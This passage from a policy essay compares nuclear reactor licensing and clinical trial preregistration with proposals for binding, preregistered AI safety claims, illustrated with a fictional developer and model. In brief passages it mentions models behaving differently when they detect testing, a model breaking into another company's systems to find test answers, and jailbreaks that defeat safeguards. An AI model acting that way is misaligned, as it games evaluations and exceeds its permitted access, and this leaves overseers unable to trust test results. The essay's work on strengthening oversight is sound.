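The restriction on methods comes closest to controlling the company's arguments. A company can adjust a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or adopt another method that the NRC has approved for that use. But it cannot switch to a more favourable method just because its old calculation shows a problem. Under California's SB 53, an AI developer could replace a test that its model had failed with an easier one, as long as it published and justified any material change to its framework.

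Companies apply the eight criteria themselves, which caused trouble under an earlier version of the rule. Companies then needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question" (Federal Register, 1999). Concerns about changes at some plants led the NRC to investigate, and it found that its staff and the industry had been interpreting the rule differently. It rewrote the criteria and defined the disputed terms. OpenAI had a similar dispute with the Midas Project, but in that case only OpenAI could rewrite the rule.

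These regulations may change again. In July 2026, the NRC issued a 553-page proposal on how companies license, modify and operate nuclear plants, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

To change a technical specification, a company must apply for a licence amendment. NRC staff review the application, and the public can take part. This is a slow way to correct a wrong limit, and it is useless during an emergency at the reactor.

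### Emergencies and temporary waivers

During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, staff needed to isolate tanks of emergency cooling water to keep the nitrogen in them out of the reactor core, but the plant's technical specifications prohibited this. Nobody had foreseen the need during licensing. The NRC (1982) gave this example when it proposed an emergency exception, which it adopted the next year as section 50.54(x). Until then, its regulations had not allowed any departure from a licence, and companies were understandably reluctant to break theirs.

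A company can now take reasonable action that departs from its licence if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and no adequate alternative within the licence is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the action first. NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky wanted this approval required because he understood that ordinary reactor operators had no training in the reasons for the specifications. The company must also telephone the NRC, beforehand if there is time.

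A review group had recommended that companies also get the agreement of the most senior NRC official available. The commissioners rejected this because it would shift responsibility for safety from the company to the regulator, and the official on site might not be qualified to judge. They planned to review each departure afterwards and penalise only unreasonable ones. An emergency exception for AI developers could likewise require a named senior employee's approval and a prompt report to the regulator.

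The NRC can also choose not to enforce a specification for a short time. According to the NRC's *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion*, it may do so if compliance would disturb the reactor unnecessarily, delay its start-up, or require a test that is inappropriate in the circumstances. Suppose a company has three days to repair a pump but needs another six hours because of a late delivery. Shutting the reactor down might be riskier than waiting, so the NRC could agree not to enforce the condition for those six hours, though the company would still be violating its licence.

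Such waivers are only for temporary problems that the company did not anticipate. They also depend on officials treating similar cases alike, and in 1994 the NRC found that its staff had not applied the policy consistently.

### Why the NRC shortened the specifications

The specifications were supposed to contain the most important conditions, but from 1969 they came to include almost all of the NRC's other requirements for running a reactor, as the NRC described in the Federal Register (1995). Companies needed a licence amendment to change any requirement in the specifications, and the number of applications rose several-fold. The NRC concluded that this had distracted its staff and the companies from the more important requirements, with "an adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety".

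One critic replied, "Perhaps if it is unquantifiable, the alleged adverse impact does not really exist." The NRC admitted that it could measure the effect only to a limited extent. The increase in applications is also weak evidence, because the number of American power reactors grew several-fold over the same period. But unnecessary specifications could plausibly do harm. A company that fails to meet a minor condition may have to change the reactor's power or shut it down, which stresses equipment and gives people more chances to make mistakes. The NRC expected shorter specifications to cause fewer of these disturbances.

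Agreeing on which specifications to remove from licences took thirteen years. In 1982, the NRC proposed keeping the most important ones in the licence and moving the others to a second list, which companies could mostly change without approval. It postponed the plan, partly because it struggled to define which specifications belonged on each list. An NRC appeal board had held in 1979 that specifications were for conditions needed to prevent an immediate threat to the public, but this standard was too general to sort hundreds of individual requirements. Studies by the NRC and the industry proposed more specific criteria in 1985. The NRC adopted a version of these criteria as interim policy in 1987 and as a rule in 1995.

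A reactor licence must now contain an operating condition for anything that meets at least one of four criteria:

1. It is an instrument that alerts the control room to a significant weakening of the boundary that contains the reactor's coolant, such as a serious leak.
2. It is a starting condition in the analysis of an accident or disturbance that threatens a barrier against radioactive release, like the pressure of 1,020.
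3. It is part of the main equipment that the analysis relies on to limit such an accident.
4. Operating experience, or a calculation of the probabilities of different accidents, has shown that it is significant to public health and safety.

The NRC explained the criteria in a 1993 policy statement (enclosed in Grimes 1994). Equipment that only detects early signs of a leak, such as a monitor for loose metal parts, does not meet the first criterion. Backup equipment generally does not meet the third. A probability calculation can add an item under the fourth criterion by showing that it is significant to safety, but it cannot by itself remove an item that meets any of the first three. This caution about removing items would make even more sense for AI, where estimates of risk are much less reliable.

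The fourth criterion drew the most criticism. The NRC's advisory committee and an industry representative wanted a clearer idea of what "significant" meant. The NRC adopted the criterion anyway and promised further guidance.

Lewis had a different concern, that once the NRC moved limits from the licence to the safety analysis report, companies could change them without giving the public a chance to intervene. Grimes answered that companies would still need approval for changes that met the criteria in section 50.59. The NRC later added that the public could take part when the agency considered the amendment that moved a limit. Neither answer fully addresses Lewis's concern, because after the move the company itself decides whether a further change needs approval. The NRC also wrote that it "requires compliance with technical specifications, and expects adherence to commitments" in the companies'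 other documents, which suggests that it regarded those commitments as less strict.

The episode is good evidence that a binding list can grow too long to be useful, although the NRC relied more on judgement than on accident data. Reactor specifications grew partly because the NRC lacked clear criteria for what to leave out. An AI developer's list could grow too long for a different reason, because a developer confined to what it lists has an incentive to pad the list.

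The NRC's criteria offer a partial solution. A developer could list only the facts that its safety argument assumes and the safeguards that it mainly relies on. But this works for reactors partly because their licences do not confine the company's arguments. If the main pump fails, a company can still point to a backup that is not in its specifications. A developer confined to its list could not do this, so it would still want to list every backup. It may be better to give developers a short list of things they must do and a longer list of grounds they may rely on.

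### What reactors have that AI models lack

The NRC can set precise limits because engineers understand how reactors fail. They know how steel behaves under pressure, and they can calculate how the pressure would rise in a particular accident. Nobody can make an equivalent calculation for an AI model. Testers can measure how many simulated attacks a model completes, but they cannot use that score to calculate the point at which the model would cause a catastrophe.

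Reactor measurements are also more trustworthy than tests of AI models. A pressure gauge gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is watching, but a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Reactor companies also work from an agreed set of accidents, which they analyse mainly in two chapters of the safety analysis report. Three Mile Island showed that the set was incomplete, and one purpose of the fourth criterion is to let the NRC learn from experience. AI developers have much less experience to draw on. A list of possible accidents written at the start of 2026 might well have omitted a model breaking into another company's systems to find the answers to a test it was taking.

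A stable, familiar design makes it easier to write a reactor's operating limits, but it is not essential. NRC's *Technical Specifications* lists standard specifications for five types of operating reactor and for a newer Westinghouse design, the AP1000, so companies with similar plants can start from the same text. An AI developer, by contrast, may replace its best model within months. Yet the NRC kept operating conditions and surveillance tests in Part 53, the licensing framework for new kinds of reactor that it completed in March 2026, according to eCFR. A company with an unfamiliar design still has to show that those conditions would keep the plant safe in the accidents it has analysed. AI developers do not yet have an adequate way to do this for their models.

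Shutting down a reactor also has more predictable results than shutting down an AI system. The reactor still needs cooling, but engineers know how much heat it will produce and for how long. An AI developer can stop its own computers far faster than a reactor cools, but it has no control over a stolen copy of the model.

These differences matter less for the safeguards around a model, many of which are fairly ordinary engineering. A developer can measure how quickly a halt order works, whether a training system has an internet connection, and what share of requests pass through a filter. If Anthropic had checked every week that its classifiers were screening all the traffic they were meant to, it would probably have found the eleven-month gap within days. Nobody knows how to write a comparable check for whether a model has dangerous goals.

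## Clinical trials that must name their outcomes in advance

There is little data on whether binding offshore operators or reactor companies to stated particulars has prevented accidents. Medicine has better data on the related question of how results change when researchers have to say beforehand what would count as success. Researchers testing a drug now generally have to register the trial publicly and name its outcomes, the measurements they will use to judge the drug. They also have to choose one or a few of these as primary outcomes, which mainly determine whether the trial succeeds.

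### Twenty chances to succeed

Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure 20 outcomes, such as blood pressure, heart attacks and days in hospital. By convention, they call a difference between the treated and untreated groups significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Each outcome then has a 95 per cent chance of showing no significant difference. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 20 show none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, which leaves about a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

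The usual test counts differences in both directions, so about half of these false results would make the drug look harmful. With 20 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false benefit is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent. Real outcomes are correlated (people with high blood pressure have more heart attacks, for example), which usually lowers the figure. Even so, researchers who chose the primary outcome after seeing the data could often report that a useless drug worked.

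If researchers measuring 20 outcomes name one as primary before the trial, an ineffective treatment has only a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a false benefit on that outcome. They can still measure the other 19, but readers will know which one was chosen in advance as the main test.

A 1997 US law created the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers have to list a trial's primary and secondary outcomes. In 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors adopted a policy that its members would not consider unregistered trials for publication.

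### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, funded them all between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent). If nothing had really changed, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 2,000 comparisons. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

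The later trials also suggest what researchers could have reported without registration. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to make those measures the primary outcomes, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 trials, depending on whether the twelve included the two that succeeded on their registered primary outcome. That is 48 to 56 per cent, close to the rate before 2000.

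Kaplan and Irvin warn that their design cannot show that registration caused the fall, because much else changed around 2000. They found evidence against some other explanations. The later trials compared drugs with placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so the drugs were not being tested against stronger alternatives. Drug companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have produced more positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute had also taken a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

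The list of trials gives two more reasons for caution. Three of the 17 early successes were reductions in deaths from any cause, an outcome that researchers are unlikely to have chosen only after seeing the results. Some of the fall may therefore have occurred because earlier researchers had already found the treatments with large effects. Twelve of the 25 later trials were first funded before 1997, when the registry did not yet exist. Their researchers must have registered them after work began, so registration could limit what they reported but not how they first designed the trials.

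A more recent review of 35 fertility trials, *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, found that the share without a significant primary result rose from 60 per cent in 2010–2015 to 75 per cent in 2021–2025. Leading journals already required registration throughout that time, so something else must have caused the rise. It may have been the growing size of the trials, or chance, since the first period had only five trials. This rise makes it harder to attribute all of the much larger change in heart research to registration.

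### Psychology papers accepted before the results

Some psychology journals offer a stronger form of advance commitment called a Registered Report. Researchers submit their question and methods, reviewers criticise them, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 of these papers with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the Registered Reports.

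The heart study compared two periods between which medical practice or research funding might have changed. This study did not, but researchers chose which format to use, and they may have preferred Registered Reports for repeating earlier studies or testing ideas they doubted. The format also both fixes the plan and commits the journal to publishing a disappointing result that might otherwise have gone unpublished. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible explanation is that the format reduces selective publication, false positives or both, but their comparison cannot separate the two effects.

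A Registered Report fixes a study's methods in advance and commits the journal to publishing the results, whether good or bad. A safety statement that bound an AI developer to its tests but let it withhold bad results would include only the first of these commitments.

### What five leading journals printed

These studies compare results with and without advance commitment, but they do not show how often researchers keep to what they registered. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those the researchers had named before the trial began. They took the earlier outcomes from the trial's protocol (its detailed plan) if a suitable one was public, and otherwise from the registry entry.

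The reported outcomes matched the planned ones in only nine of the 67 trials. In the other 58, researchers had left out outcomes, added new ones or swapped primary and secondary outcomes without telling readers. Across all the trials, the papers omitted 19 of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 367 of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also contained 365 new outcomes not identified as new, an average of more than five per trial.

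Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

All five journals were on a public list of those endorsing CONSORT, a set of standards for reporting trials. CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes after a trial begins if they disclose the change and give reasons. The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that the journal had never required authors to comply, that it lacked the space for every planned outcome, and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. But its papers included 63 undeclared new outcomes, and each trial in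 the project took between one and seven hours to check. *JAMA*'s editors thought inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries.

The *BMJ* issued a formal correction to one trial, and the *Annals* corrected a statement about access to another trial's protocol. No other formal corrections followed.

Some of the editors' points were reasonable. A missing secondary outcome may appear in a later paper, and many discrepancies would not change a trial's main conclusion. The *New England Journal* rejected every letter, yet its authors reported primary outcomes more accurately than authors in the other four journals. Goldacre and colleagues counted departures from the plan but did not judge whether each one misled doctors or harmed patients. They also sampled only prestigious journals over a few weeks.

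The count seems reliable. The team published its working for every trial, and authors who examined it found two errors among 756 discrepancies. A 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, which Goldacre and colleagues summarise, found similar problems. The typical study identified a discrepancy in primary outcomes in 31 per cent of its trials. Eight of the studies also examined how the switching affected results, and found that it favoured significant ones in half the trials.

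### Does registration work without enforcement?

COMPare gives good evidence that researchers often depart from their registered plans when journals do not check. It gives weaker evidence that enforcement would fix this, because none of the five journals enforced registration strictly enough to serve as a comparison. However, the same journals' 2005 policy, which threatened to refuse unregistered trials, suggests that enforcement can matter. Goldacre and colleagues consider it the main reason more researchers began using registries.

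This may also help to reconcile COMPare with the heart trials, where advance commitment appeared to have a large effect. The agency that paid for the heart trials also helped run most of the later ones, so someone with authority over the researchers knew the plan. This explanation is a guess, because Kaplan and Irvin did not compare closely supervised trials with others.

A written claim by an AI developer does little unless someone checks it and can demand a correction, as was true for BP with its broken firewater pump. A registry entry also has to be the only authoritative version. For one trial, the COMPare team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. A developer with a safety framework, a system card and a legal compliance document could easily make conflicting claims across the three.

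### Silent and declared changes

A second possible lesson is that changes to outcomes do less harm when researchers declare them. This seems likely, but none of these studies measured it. COMPare counted a declared change as correct reporting without assessing whether the reason for it was good. Researchers also declared only about 58 of the roughly 423 new outcomes.

The reason to declare changes is that readers can then account for the number of outcomes tested. If they know that a successful outcome was one of 20, they can demand stronger evidence. One simple method is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by 20, so that each outcome must meet a threshold of 0.25 per cent. The chance of at least one false positive among the 20 then falls from 64 per cent to about 5 per cent. Readers cannot make that correction if the researchers don't disclose the change, or if they disclose the new outcome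 but not how many others they tried.

Declaring a changed outcome can still mislead readers, because many read only a paper's headline result, and the researchers may have chosen the new outcome because it made the drug look good. The declaration at least gives critics a change to investigate. A developer's amendment to its stated grounds would likewise be more useful if it listed the other tests the developer had tried. Courts don't require that much of a prosecutor who amends a bill of particulars.

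### Whether advance commitment prevents discovery

Editors at the *Annals* objected that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor choices. Planning ahead matters in science, they wrote, but "it is not an altar at which to worship". Researchers held to a bad plan may miss the most important thing in their data. Penicillin is the usual example of an unplanned discovery.

Registration still allows researchers to run analyses they did not plan, as long as they label the results exploratory, meaning that they found them by searching and have not yet tested them on new data. The COMPare team did this in its own study when it added two measurements at the end and told readers that they were not in the original plan.

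Labelling a finding as exploratory may lead people to take it less seriously even when it is true. In the Coronary Drug Project, an early heart trial, the planned follow-up showed no effect on deaths. A later, unplanned follow-up found that patients who had taken niacin died less often. Kaplan and Irvin counted the trial as showing no effect. That was the right way to judge the original claim, but a patient would still want to know about the later result and whether anyone had repeated it.

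*Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, favours compulsory preregistration for AI research. It acknowledges that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers who have tried it generally recommend it.

Labelling a finding exploratory should lower confidence in a reassuring result much more than in a confirmed danger. If a tester looks in 20 places and finds one way to make a model design a weapon, finding nothing in the other 19 does not make the discovery a fluke, provided the tester can reproduce it. OpenAI had not planned to find out whether its models would break into Hugging Face, but it would have been absurd to discount the break-in for that reason.

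### Preregistering AI safety tests

Drug researchers usually hope to find an effect and AI developers testing for danger usually hope to find none, but both are tempted to report only the results they hoped for. For example, if a model has a dangerous ability and each of five independent tests has a 70 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one test misses it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. A developer that ran all five tests and published only the most reassuring one could usually report no sign of the ability.

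Several proposals from 2026 would make this harder. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors of AI companies specify their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they know the results. The auditors would choose their own methods instead of just checking the company's, and could widen an audit if they found a new problem. The choice of methods matters because a developer can preregister a test that is too easy to pass, and following the plan would not fix that.

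In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues describe the process in more detail. Evaluators decide on their goals, design and analysis, then file the plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting the main data. They can make the plan public or share it only with a trusted third party, which would suit tests whose details could help attackers. They may depart from the plan but must explain each departure in their final report. Carro and colleagues complain that current system cards give very little information about why developers chose the tests they report, or whether they ran others and left them out.

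Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, comes closest to proposing a statement of particulars. Developers would register the kinds of harm they are testing for, the rate of harm the test could detect, how they will sample, and what result would justify releasing the model. The detectable rate matters because a test that finds no harm may show very little. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000, and tries 520 prompts without seeing any harm. That would happen 59 per cent of the time at the higher rate and 77 per cent at the lower one, so the result hardly distinguishes them. If the rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would favour the lower rate by nearly 14 to 1.

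Kaur calculates that even 100,000 independent prompts cannot give useful reassurance about harms rarer than roughly one in 70,000. If a number like this were on record, a developer could not later present a small test as evidence that a catastrophe was very unlikely. Testers can do better with methods that sharply separate safe models from dangerous ones, but they would have to show that their methods do this.

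A rigid plan could also hide danger, because testers trying to find the most a model can do often have to change their prompts when it refuses or misunderstands. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, allows for such changes in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It asks testers to define beforehand what they are measuring, then record each change to the method, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

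Some researchers already work this way. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage by AI agents, fixed its criteria before testing the models set aside for confirmation. It later tested two Claude models under the same rules but, as its plan required, labelled those results exploratory and left them out of the main totals. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), however, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", and reports that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety result.

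*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting on AI tests, includes an entry for whether a test's designers preregistered it. None of 635 benchmarks had that entry filled in, according to a Manifund funding pitch for a tool that would make such commitments tamper-evident. The figure covers only the design of benchmarks, so it would not include a developer that privately registered a plan for using one. Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute has said it uses preregistration in its own work.

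Carro and colleagues also concede that their protocol may be counterproductive when evaluators have very little time, as they often do just before a release. Developers could avoid much of this problem by registering their tests before the model is ready. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) went further. It registered its data, settings, analysis and rules for including future models in March 2026, then ran the study on six models that companies released afterwards. Those models' results could not have influenced the plan, because the models did not exist when it was written.

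## A binding statement for one frontier model, tested against the cases

A developer could file the grounds of a safety claim in advance, much as medical researchers register the outcomes a trial will measure. Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, is about to sell a model called Heron 2, and its system card ends, "The risk of severe cyber misuse is acceptably low." Larkfield could later defend that claim with any evidence it liked, so the claim must be narrower before anyone can hold the company to it.

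### A statement for an invented model

Larkfield might file the following particulars. All the names and figures in the table are fictional.

| Entry | Larkfield's text |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The risk that customers will use Heron 2 to cause more than $500 million of damage in a cyberattack is acceptably low. |
| Model and setting | Version 2.1, as sold to the public from 1 March. We make no claim here about staff use or the version for vetted security researchers. |
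| Ground relied on | Our safeguard blocks nearly all requests for serious help with an attack, and we close an account after five blocked requests. |
| Reasoning | An attack on this scale needs at least ten such requests to succeed. |
| Test and pass mark | Each month an outside laboratory sends 2,000 new requests from the fourth edition of its misuse test. The safeguard must block at least 95 per cent. |
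| What ends the claim | A score below 95 per cent; a change to the model or the safeguard; a known jailbreak that gets more than half of the test requests through; or 1 September. |
| Grounds not relied on | That Heron 2 lacks the skill for such an attack, which we have not tested. That we vet our customers. |

OpenAI makes a claim like Larkfield's in both vague and precise forms in its documents on its Astra models. It describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which nobody could refute without knowing how much counts as significant. It has also reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. To turn this result into a particular, OpenAI would need to identify the tests, let an outsider run them, and name the score at which it would stop relying on refusals.

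The version of the test matters because tests of AI models quickly become outdated. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian company's blog, the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. A claim that a model "scores below 50 per cent on ExploitBench" could therefore be true or false depending on which version the developer meant.

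The reasoning entry is there because Feakins and colleagues complained of test results placed directly under a safety claim with no argument to connect them. Larkfield's argument can be checked with arithmetic. If each harmful request independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that an attacker gets ten through before the fifth block is less than one in ten billion. However, a reviewer might notice that attackers can open new accounts. An attacker who carries work from one account to the next would get about one request through for every four accounts, and would reach ten with about 38 accounts, which criminals can easily obtain. Larkfield would have to add a way of detecting linked accounts, and a test of it, before anyone should accept the statement. The rest of the example assumes that it has.

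The last entry stops Larkfield from later claiming that it had been relying on something else. Without that entry, "safeguard" might turn out to include customer vetting, just as "not authorised" turned out to cover forged prescriptions in the Bronx pharmacy case.

### Three events under three rules

The statement's effect depends on the rule that accompanies it. With no confinement, Larkfield may defend its conclusion on any ground at any time. Strict confinement limits it to the grounds it filed on release day. With recorded amendment, it may add or replace a ground by filing a dated change with supporting evidence, but it cannot use the new ground to defend what it did before that date.

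| Event | No confinement | Strict confinement | Recorded amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In May the safeguard scores 94.8 per cent | Larkfield calls the shortfall trivial and carries on | The claim ends, even if the safeguard is as good as ever | Larkfield reports the score and can file a better test |
| Larkfield updates the model | It keeps using the old results if they suit it | It has no ground for the new version | It repeats the test and files the new version before release |
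| The safeguard fails, but the model proves incapable | It switches to inability | It loses, although the model is safe | It can rely on inability from the day it files the evidence |

In May, the safeguard blocked 1,896 of 2,000 requests, four short of the pass mark. This could easily be bad luck. Suppose the safeguard really blocks 95.5 per cent of such requests and never gets worse. It would still score below 95 per cent in about one month in eight, because some months' requests would happen to be harder. Over the six months of the statement, it would have a better than even chance of failing at least once. A single pass mark set this close to the true figure can therefore easily fail a safeguard that has not got worse.

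Larkfield could fix this by amending the test so that a low score leads to a retest with 10,000 new requests, and only a second failure ends the claim. A safeguard with a true rate of 95.5 per cent would then have less than a 1 per cent chance of losing its claim in six months. If the true rate dropped to 94 per cent, the safeguard would still have about a 97 per cent chance of failing both tests in any given month. These figures assume that the requests are independent, and the scores will vary more if the laboratory sends many variants of the same request. Without confinement, Larkfield could ignore the score of 94.8 per cent, probably rightly, but it could also ignore later scores of 93 and 90 per cent.

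An update to the model is a better reason to end a claim, because a new version can have abilities that the old one lacked. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model could not complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed another simulation, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, though with so few attempts that rise could be chance. If a developer had written "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" without naming a version, the claim would have become wrong even though the developer had not released a new model.

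Strict confinement works badly for updates. If Larkfield finds a security hole in April, it must either leave the hole open or release a safer version for which it has no stated ground. Under the amendment rule, it would rerun the test, file the result and then release the fix. For an emergency repair, it could release first and file within 48 hours. It could also cover routine updates in advance, as British offshore operators may do with planned changes.

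The safeguard fails in June, when a researcher publishes a jailbreak that gets 80 per cent of harmful requests through. Larkfield's reassuring calculation assumed that attempts succeed or fail independently, but a jailbreak makes them succeed together. An attacker using it has about an 87 per cent chance of getting ten requests through before the fifth block. Outside testers then switch off every safeguard, give Heron 2 a simulated company network to attack, and find that it always gets stuck after the first few steps. Even with the jailbreak, customers could not have used it to cause $500 million of damage.

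With no confinement, the outcome for Larkfield is right, but there may be no record that it spent three months relying on a safeguard that a single jailbreak could defeat. Strict confinement leads to the wrong outcome, because people lose a useful and harmless model. Recorded amendment lets Larkfield keep selling Heron 2 once it has filed the new ground. The new ground does not help if a regulator later asks whether the company had good reason to release the model in March, because Larkfield had not tested the model's ability then. The Federal Trade Commission's rule on advertising claims similarly separates the two questions.

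### How quickly inability expires

Larkfield's new ground may not last long. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours. The network had weak security and no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. A developer might reasonably have argued then that no model had been shown to do so.

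AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes it as a company network that had been through a security design review and had no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, taking a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November, broke in on all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The institute's chief executive had expected the simulation to last much longer.

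If OpenAI had filed a particular in July saying that its best model could not break into a hardened network unaided, GPT-5.6 Sol's results on Zero Energy would have supported it. By mid-November OpenAI had a better model and the statement was false. The same statement about GPT-5.6 Sol would not have become false when the better model appeared, which is a good reason to name the version. It could still be wrong. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts, so an inability claim should state how hard the testers tried.

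Whether the Zero Energy results refute a claim also depends on the claim's exact wording. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results concern only ability. Thesis9 adds that a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, that no security team was watching, and that the network was smaller than most companies' networks. The results refute "the model cannot take over a hardened network once it has a foothold inside", but not "the model cannot break in from outside" or "the model cannot do this without being noticed". AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately, so a developer relying on the claim that its model cannot break in from outside might soon have to amend its statement again.

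Developers also need to decide how much evidence should end an inability claim. In August, while still testing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability. Ending the claim when the developer cannot rule out the ability is better than waiting for proof of it, because otherwise the developer could rely on the claim through months of ambiguous results.

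AISI's figures give a rough idea of how long such claims should last. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models were well above both trends. Over six months, the November estimate implies growth by a factor of 1.7 and the February estimate a factor of 2.4. A developer whose newest model was half as capable as its danger level would have expected that margin to last six months under the November estimate, but not under the February one. A fixed version improves more slowly, through better tools and prompts. Larkfield's claim about Heron 2 could perhaps run for three months, provided it ends with any new version.

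### Grounds that back each other up, and claims that must all hold

Larkfield could file several grounds instead of depending on a single fragile one. Whether this makes the statement stronger depends on how the grounds are connected. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes "alternative" arguments, which each support the conclusion independently, from "complementary" arguments, which each cover only part of it.

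Suppose Larkfield has a safeguard, inability and customer vetting, and each is 80 per cent likely to hold and enough by itself. If they are independent, the chance that at least one holds is

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, or 99.2 per cent.

With only one of them, the chance is 80 per cent. Under strict confinement, a developer that has all three but files only one would therefore lose one time in five, rather than the one time in 125 it would lose if it filed all three. This gives developers a strong reason to list everything they have.

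Now suppose Larkfield files ten particulars that must all hold, such as a pass mark, a repair time and a limit on linked accounts, and each is 98 per cent likely to hold. The chance that all ten do is

0.98¹⁰ = 0.817, or about 82 per cent.

Larkfield would breach its statement nearly one time in five, even though it had been careful about every item. Most such breaches might have nothing to do with danger. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found the same difficulty in a small fragment of the cyber inability template that AISI researchers published in 2024. All seven parts of the fragment had to hold, so to be 95 per cent confident in its conclusion, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part, which they thought would be very hard to reach.

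These calculations change if the same cause can defeat several items at once. Shared causes have opposite effects on the two kinds of list.

| | All items independent | One cause decides them all |
|---|---|---|
| Three grounds at 80 per cent, any one enough | 99.2% | 80% |
| Ten particulars at 98 per cent, all needed | 82% | 98% |

Shared causes of failure make backup grounds much less useful. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example with ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but once in ten times if they always fail together, in which case nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai examined seven AI safety techniques and tentatively concluded that they share many of the ways they could fail.

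Even an unlikely shared cause of failure can greatly weaken a safety case. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Heron 2 recognises tests and behaves differently in them, that this would defeat all three of Larkfield's grounds, and that each ground is still 80 per cent likely to hold overall. The chance that at least one holds is about 90 per cent, compared with 99.2 per cent if the grounds were independent, so the risk that all three fail is more than twelve times higher. Nobody could see this by reading the grounds separately, so the statement should have an entry in which the developer names anything that could defeat more than one of them.

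Larkfield breaches its statement less often when failures of the ten required particulars share causes, because the failures then tend to happen together rather than at ten different times. But a developer should not want its safeguards to fail together just to reduce breaches. It would do better to require fewer particulars and build some tolerance into each one, as with the retest.

### The earlier cases compared

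| Practice | Who is bound | To what | Who checks | How changes are made | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of particulars | Prosecutor | The acts named in the bill | The defendant, then a judge | Openly, and with more difficulty once the trial starts | Excluded evidence, sometimes a new trial |
| Reasons for an agency decision | US federal agency | The reasons it gave when it acted | Challengers, then a court | By a new decision | The case goes back to the agency |
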